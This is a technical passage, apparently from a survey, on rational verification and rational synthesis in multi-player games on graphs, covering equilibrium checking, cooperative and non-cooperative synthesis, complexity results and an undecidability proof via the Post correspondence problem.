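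The automaton may also be nondeterministic, which suits a protocol that leaves its users some freedom. The problem is then to check whether every profile the protocol allows is an equilibrium.

The complexity rises when the input describes the players separately. If ten players each have an automaton with ten states, the combined automaton can have 10^10 states. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin proved in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* that checking a profile given this way is PSPACE-complete when the preferences are defined by automata.

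Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge (2017) prove the same complexity in *Iterated Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* for players who control Boolean variables and must reach their goals after finitely many steps. In one of their examples, the manager of a file-sharing network wants one client to upload at odd steps and the other at even steps until the downloads are complete. Their logic can express this goal, but LTL cannot. If the clients follow this pattern and the manager marks each download as complete at the right time, all three reach their goals, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

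### Can one component rely on the others?

A developer often controls only one component and has already written its program. The developer then has to check whether the specification holds for every rational response by the other components. Brice and colleagues call the fixed component Leader. A response is rational if no player other than Leader can gain by changing only its own strategy. Leader's strategy need not be the best one for Leader.

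We can build Leader's program into the graph by recording the program's state in each vertex and keeping only those of Leader's moves that the program allows. Leader then has no choices left and becomes the observer. The rational responses to the program are the equilibria of the new game, so we need only check whether Leader wins in all of them. If the program is nondeterministic, an extra player, who always gets payoff 0, makes the remaining choices.

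Suppose player 1 in the five-vertex game is a program that always moves to v1. Player 2's only rational response is to move to b, so the specification "the token visits b" holds for every rational response, although it does not hold in every equilibrium of the original game. If the program always moves to a instead, the specification fails whatever player 2 does. The synthesis problem is to find a program that meets the specification, rather than to check a given one.

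The table lists the complexities that Brice and colleagues give for both checks. "Every response" means checking that Leader's payoff is above a given bound for every rational response.

| Players' payoffs | Is the profile a Nash equilibrium? | Is it subgame-perfect? | Every Nash response | Every subgame-perfect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | In P | In P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
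| Reaching a target quickly | In P | In P | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | In P | In P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Discounted sum | In P | In P | Decidability open | Decidability open |
| Energy | In P; coNP-complete for nondeterministic automata | coNP-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Checking a complete plan is much easier than reasoning about all rational responses, as the undecidable cases show. As with constrained existence, an algorithm can still find every counterexample for Nash responses in energy games, and with discounted sums it can confirm every case where the program is good enough.

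For automaton-defined preferences, Bruyère and colleagues prove that checking a fixed program is PSPACE-complete, whether the specification has to hold for some rational response or for all of them. If the program is nondeterministic, checking that every strategy it allows is good against every response is still PSPACE-complete. But it is undecidable whether every strategy it allows has at least one good response. A counterexample is a strategy for which all responses are bad, and searching for one is a synthesis problem.

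### When there is no equilibrium to check

If a game has no equilibrium, every specification holds in all of its equilibria. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so both "player 1 wins" and "player 1 loses" pass the check. EVE also returns yes in such cases, so a user should first check that an equilibrium exists.

Brice and colleagues call this problem the "temptation of chaos", since a program could pass by leaving the others without any rational response. Among the games in the last table, it arises only for subgame-perfect equilibria with long-run averages. Suppose we add a Leader, who owns no vertex and always gets payoff 0, to the game from the previous section in which two players pass a token back and forth until one stops. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so Leader passes a check that every subgame-perfect response gives Leader more than 1.

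Achaotic rational verification therefore considers only the responses that are as rational as possible. The algorithm first finds the smallest ε for which some response leaves no player able to gain more than ε by deviating after any history. It then checks whether every response within this bound satisfies the specification.

In the token game, the smallest ε is 1. One such response is for both players to stop whenever they have the token. Player 2 could then get 2 instead of 1 by passing the token back and letting player 1 stop, and no deviation gains more than 1. Leader still gets 0, so the check now correctly fails.

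Having to find the smallest ε makes the problem harder. An algorithm can find it by binary search, using an NP solver at each step to check whether a suitable response exists for a given ε, and then make one final query about the specification. Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is P^NP-complete.

Brice's thesis revises the definition for nondeterministic programs so that each strategy a program allows has its own smallest ε. The 2023 version uses one value of ε for all these strategies, so a strategy that requires a larger ε has no responses to check and passes automatically.

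This solution does not help when players only win or lose and use pure strategies. Any ε below 1 gives the same equilibria as ε = 0, and ε = 1 makes every strategy profile an equilibrium.

### What does a positive answer guarantee?

One objection to rational verification is that agents may never reach an equilibrium. They may not know each other's goals, or may be unable to compute equilibrium strategies, since this can take doubly exponential time with LTL goals. If they don't reach an equilibrium, a specification that holds in every equilibrium may still fail in practice.

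It can also fail when every player chooses an equilibrium strategy but the players expect different equilibria. In the five-vertex game, "the token never visits c" holds in every equilibrium. Suppose player 1 expects the equilibrium in which both win and moves to v1, while player 2 expects the one in which both lose and plans to move from v1 to c. Their combined strategies are not an equilibrium, and the token goes to c.

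Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion, solves the problem in this case, because the only such equilibrium is the one in which both players win. Other games have several subgame-perfect equilibria, and the players still need a way to agree on one. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* treats Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point, not the only reasonable standard.

If a specification holds in some equilibrium, a designer can publish that equilibrium's strategies. The agents then don't have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind, and none of them gains by deviating alone. Without the published strategies, however, the agents might not find this equilibrium, or might prefer another one. If the specification holds in no equilibrium, every plan that achieves it gives at least one agent a reason to deviate, so the designer has to change the rules or the incentives.

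All these answers also depend on modelling the agents' goals correctly. If player 2 wanted to visit c instead of b, the play v0 v1 c c c … would be an equilibrium outcome, and "the token never visits c" would no longer hold in every equilibrium. Model checking doesn't use the agents' goals, so a specification that holds on every run still holds if the agents are irrational or the designer has misunderstood what they want.

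## How is it used to design a system that others will respond to?

A developer who has not yet written a program can choose it with the other agents' responses in mind. Rational synthesis is the problem of finding a good strategy for one player, the system, when the other players respond with an equilibrium among themselves. The system is player 0, who announces a strategy and keeps to it. As in the verification of a finished program, a response is rational if none of the other players can gain by changing only their own strategy. The problem has two forms:

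- Cooperative: is there a strategy for the system, and a rational response to it, with which the system wins?
- Non-cooperative: is there a strategy with which the system wins whatever rational response the others choose?

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the cooperative form, and Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi later added the non-cooperative form. In traditional synthesis, by contrast, the system must win against every possible behaviour of its environment.

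Fisman and colleagues describe two computers that share files. Each wants to download infinitely often but can download only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. Computer 0 cannot force a win, because computer 1 might never upload. But if computer 0 always tries to download, uploads at the first step, and from then on uploads exactly when computer 1 uploaded one step earlier, computer 1 can download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often. Every rational response then lets both computers win, so this strategy solves even the non-cooperative form of the problem.

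The cooperative form suits a designer who can recommend a strategy to everyone. For instance, a programmer who implements a published standard usually expects other programs to follow it too. Koide, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, consider the cooperative form optimistic because a real system can rarely make such recommendations.

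### A game where the two answers differ

Suppose the token starts on p, where player 1 can keep it or move it to q. Once it reaches q, it stays there. The system's goal is for the token to reach q, while player 1's goal is for it to reach a third vertex, r, which has no incoming edge from p or q.

Player 1 loses whatever happens, so every strategy for player 1 is a rational response. If player 1 moves to q, the system wins, so the cooperative answer is yes. If player 1 stays on p forever, the system cannot avoid losing, so the non-cooperative answer is no.

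If we add an edge from q to r and let the system choose the move at q, the non-cooperative answer becomes yes. The system announces that it will move from q to r. Player 1 can then win by moving to q, so staying on p forever is no longer rational. If the system instead announced that it would stay on q, player 1 would again have no reason to leave p. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues use this version with the added edge as their example.

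### How the cooperative form differs from constrained existence

The cooperative form is almost the same as the constrained existence problem in which the system must win (x_0 = y_0 = 1) and the other players' results are unconstrained. The only difference is that a Nash equilibrium also requires the system to have no profitable deviation. When players only win or lose, a winning system cannot have a profitable deviation, so the two problems are the same.

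Whether the system commits to a strategy can matter when payoffs have more than two levels. Suppose a customer can leave a shop, which gives both a payoff of 1, or place an order. The shop then does good work, which gives both 2, or poor work, which gives the shop 3 and the customer 0. No Nash equilibrium gives the shop at least 2, because the shop would switch from good work to poor work, and the customer would leave rather than order poor work. But if the shop is the system and commits to good work, the customer's only rational response is to order, and the shop gets 2.

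An algorithm for the cooperative form therefore applies the usual test for equilibrium outcomes to every player except the system. The system still helps punish deviations. Its single announced strategy can include its part in every punishment, because everyone in a turn-based game can see who deviated.

### Why the non-cooperative form is harder

Condurache, Filiot and colleagues show that the non-cooperative form cannot be solved as a two-player game in which the system must ensure that every play either satisfies its objective or fails the winning-region test. In the game with an edge from q to r, player 1's winning region is only {r}, because the system could stay on q. The play that stays on p forever passes the test, and the system cannot prevent it, so this method would wrongly give the answer no.

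The winning regions depend on the system's strategy, so they should not be computed before that strategy is chosen. Once the system has committed to moving to r, player 1 can force a win from p, so staying at p is not rational. An algorithm therefore has to search for the system's strategy and work out the other players' resulting opportunities at the same time.

Condurache, Filiot and colleagues prove that a strategy for the system solves the non-cooperative form if and only if every play consistent with it meets one of these conditions:

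- The system wins.
- Some other player loses, but could at some point have switched to a strategy that was certain to win, given the system's announced strategy.

The algorithm treats the system's strategy as an infinite tree whose branches are the plays the other players can still produce. A tree automaton checks the condition on every branch. Deciding whether the automaton accepts any tree amounts to solving a game between Eve, who builds the system's strategy, and Adam, who moves for all the other players.

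Each position records the current vertex and two sets of players. W contains the players who, Eve claims, can force a win from here. D contains the players who have passed up such an opportunity. The sets change as follows:

1. When the token is on a vertex of a player i who is in neither set, Eve may claim that a particular move lets i force a win. If Adam makes this move, i joins W. If he makes another, i joins D.
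2. While i is in W, Eve names a winning move at each of i's vertices. If Adam makes a different move, i passes from W to D.
3. A player in D stays there.

Eve wins if every player who stays in W wins the play and either the system wins or some player in D loses. With safety objectives, the losing player must have joined D before visiting a bad vertex, because an opportunity that arises after the visit comes too late.

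In the example, Eve plans to move from q to r, and at the start she claims that moving to q wins for player 1. If Adam moves to q, player 1 joins W and wins at r, and the system wins because the token has visited q. If Adam keeps the token on p, player 1 joins D. If the token then stays on p forever, player 1 loses while in D, and if it later moves to q, the system wins. Eve therefore wins in every case.

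With 20 players besides the system, there are 3^20 combinations of W and D, about 3.5 billion. But each player changes status at most twice, so a single play goes through at most 41 combinations. For reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, the algorithm can stop each play when a position repeats, which happens after polynomially many steps. It can therefore explore the plays one at a time using polynomial memory.

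Parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives need a longer record, which lists the vertices in the order of their latest visits. The resulting parity game has exponential size and polynomially many priorities, so an algorithm can solve it in exponential time.

### The cost of guarding against every response

The table gives the complexities for turn-based games in which all players have the same kind of objective. Most of these bounds come from Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, but the cooperative bound for Rabin objectives comes from the earlier results on constrained existence.

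| Objective | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; in exponential time | NP-hard and coNP-hard; in PSPACE |
| Streett | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; in exponential time | PSPACE-complete |
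| Rabin | In P with parallel NP queries; NP-hard and coNP-hard | PSPACE-hard; in exponential time | PSPACE-complete |
| Muller, with a formula | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard; in exponential time | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | Complete for doubly exponential time | Complete for doubly exponential time | Complete for doubly exponential time |

The difference is greatest for Büchi objectives, where the cooperative form is in P and the non-cooperative form is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. The system sets the variables of the player who wants the formula true, and player B sets the others.

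Each literal also has its own player. When the token visits a literal, that literal's player can end the game at a vertex where everyone wins, or let the game continue. Once every variable has a value, B picks a clause and the system picks a literal from it. Everyone then wins except the system and that literal's player.

If the chosen literal is true, the token has visited it, so the literal's player could have won by ending the game there. That player had a reason to deviate, so the play is not the outcome of a rational response and the system's loss doesn't count. If the literal is false, its player never had a move, so the response may be rational and the system fails. The system therefore succeeds exactly when it can make every clause true whatever B does.

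Fixing the number of players makes the problem much easier for the simplest objectives, but with parity objectives, the non-cooperative form is still NP-hard with three players and coNP-hard with four. The 2026 algorithm for two-player parity games does not remove this difficulty, because Eve's objective combines the parity objectives of several players.

For linear temporal logic, researchers originally solved both forms by translating them into Strategy Logic. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes triply exponential time for the non-cooperative form, and that a later method using tree automata reduced this to doubly exponential time. *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* gives separate tight complexity bounds in terms of the size of the game graph, the system's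 objectives and the other players' objectives.

### When the others move at the same time

In a concurrent game, whether a player has a better action can depend on what the others do at the same step. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard therefore split each round of the game between Eve and Adam into four moves:

1. Eve chooses the system's action and the actions of the players in W.
2. Adam proposes an action for every player except the system.
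3. Eve sees this proposal and may name a better action for any player who is in neither W nor D.
4. Adam chooses the actions that the players actually take.

If Eve names a better action for player i and Adam keeps his proposal, i joins D. If he instead changes only i's action to the one she named, i joins W, and Eve must show that i can win from there. The players see each other's actions in this model, so they always know who deviated.

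The upper bounds are the same as for turn-based games. Solving the problem takes at most polynomial memory for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, and at most exponential time for Muller objectives. With a fixed number of players, it takes at most polynomial time for the first four objectives and at most polynomial memory for Muller objectives.

Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard warn that in concurrent games the non-cooperative form may accept a strategy that leaves the others without a rational response, for example by leading them into a game of matching pennies. One remedy is to require at least one rational response. Another is to consider only games in which at most one player other than the system has a real choice at each state. Once the system's strategy is fixed, such a game behaves like a turn-based one and always has an equilibrium.

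### Reaching a target cheaply

When each player wants to reach a target at the lowest cost, the sets W and D no longer contain enough information. A player may reach the target in ten steps when it could have done so in eight. Checking a strategy therefore requires comparing the costs of different branches, and nobody has found a bound that would make this decidable in general.

According to *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, the non-cooperative form is NP-complete, like the cooperative one, if only one player responds to the system. The conference version claimed that this case was PSPACE-hard, but its proof did not account for the player deviating at an earlier choice. With two or more responding players, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, and it is not known whether any algorithm solves it. If costs may be negative, it is undecidable.

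The same paper studies responding players who act as a team instead of each pursuing their own target. The team accepts a play if no other play lowers one member's cost without raising another's. With such a team, the cooperative form is PSPACE-complete.

### Ignoring empty threats

If the others may respond with any Nash equilibrium, the system must also handle responses based on threats nobody would carry out. Requiring the responses to be subgame-perfect equilibria rules these out, so the system has fewer responses to handle.

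Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues use a game between two provers and a challenger to solve the non-cooperative form for subgame-perfect responses. The first prover builds the system's strategy. The challenger proposes a response to that strategy in which the system loses. The second prover tries to show that some player could gain by deviating from this response after some history, or that the system in fact wins.

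As in the two-prover game for automaton-defined preferences, the first prover must not see the exchange between the other two, here because the system has to commit to one strategy before the others respond. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues then translate the game with hidden information into a much larger two-player parity game where everything is visible.

For parity objectives, the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, or exponential time if the number of players is fixed. For reachability objectives with a fixed number of players, it takes polynomial time. For parity objectives, the cooperative form with subgame-perfect responses is only NP-complete.

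### Strategies that toss coins

Koide and colleagues study the non-cooperative form in stochastic games, where the system must win with at least a given probability. If all players use stationary strategies, which may randomise but have no memory, the problem can be solved in triply exponential time for Muller objectives.

The algorithm tries every choice of which moves have positive probability and, for each choice, finds the sets of vertices where the token may stay forever. As in the constrained problem for stationary strategies, it turns the question into a statement about real numbers. The statement is that the system can choose probabilities such that, whatever probabilities the others choose, its payoff is high enough if no other player can gain by deviating. The best known method for checking such statements takes doubly exponential time, and writing this one down adds another exponential.

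If the other players cannot randomise, exponential memory is enough. Koide and colleagues also show that the problem can be solved in exponential time if each strategy depends only on the last t vertices visited, where t is at most proportional to the size of the game. But they prove that a variant is undecidable even for pure strategies with finite memory.

### Preferences that make synthesis undecidable

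The two forms differ more sharply in difficulty when automata define the players' preferences by comparing plays. In both forms, the system must achieve a play that it prefers to a given lasso. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues prove that the cooperative form is PSPACE-complete, while the non-cooperative form is undecidable even with one player besides the system.

The cooperative algorithm combines the automata that recognise equilibrium outcomes, except the one for the system's own deviations. It then looks for a play that all the combined automata accept and that the system prefers to the lasso.

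The undecidability proof uses an infinite version of the Post correspondence problem. The input gives two spellings, L and R, for each letter of an alphabet. The question is whether some infinite sequence of letters produces the same infinite word in both spellings. For example:

| Letter | Spelling L | Spelling R |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 01 |
| y | 10 | 01 |

The sequence x y y y … is a solution because both of its spellings are 010101…. A sequence that starts with y cannot be a solution, because one spelling starts with 1 and the other with 0.

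The system chooses one letter at a time. After each letter, player 1 either asks for another or stops the sequence by choosing L or R. The token then spells the latest letter in the way player 1 chose, and the system chooses an infinite word to follow it. The system's strategy therefore fixes an infinite sequence of letters and, for each point where player 1 could stop, the word that would follow.

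No play satisfies the system's objective, so the system succeeds only if player 1 has no rational response. For every play, player 1 must therefore be able to switch to one they prefer. The table shows the required chain of preferences when the system chooses x y y y … and writes the correct words.

| Player 1's plan | Resulting word | What player 1 would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for letters for ever | None | L after letter 1 |
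| L after letter 3 | 101010… | L after letter 2 |
| L after letter 2 | 101010… | L after letter 1 |
| L after letter 1 | 010101… | R after letter 1 |
| R after letter 1 | 010101… | R after letter 2 |
| R after letter 2 | 010101… | R after letter 3 |

The chain never ends, so player 1 can always do better. But apart from the first row, each preference holds only if the two words fit together. Player 1 prefers L after letter 1 to L after letter 2 only if the word for letter 1 is the spelling of letter 1 followed by the word for letter 2. The same condition applies to later letters and to spelling R. To meet these conditions, the system must write the correct L and R spellings of its whole sequence.

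Player 1 prefers R after letter 1 to L after letter 1 only if the two words are identical. If they differ, L after letter 1 is a rational response because no alternative is better, so the system fails. The system therefore has a successful strategy exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution. A finite automaton can check each preference because it only compares two words that are identical or shifted by the length of one spelling.

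The cooperative form avoids this difficulty because it requires only one suitable play. In the non-cooperative form, the preferences link infinitely many branches of the system's strategy, and these links can force the branches to encode a solution. When players can only win or lose, each branch requires only a finite record of which players missed a chance to win.

The result holds even when player 1 always has a rational response. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues add an opening move that lets player 1 go to a separate part of the game, where the system can satisfy its requirement. Player 1 cannot compare the plays there with any others, so going there is always rational. The system must still prevent every rational response in the original part, so the problem remains undecidable.

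Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues show that no algorithm can confirm every yes-answer to the non-cooperative form, and that none can confirm every no-answer. Their proof uses a stricter version of the correspondence problem, in which one particular letter must occur infinitely often. They suggest that the non-cooperative form may become decidable again if automata can check the preferences by reading the two plays separately, for example when a player sorts plays into finitely many grades.
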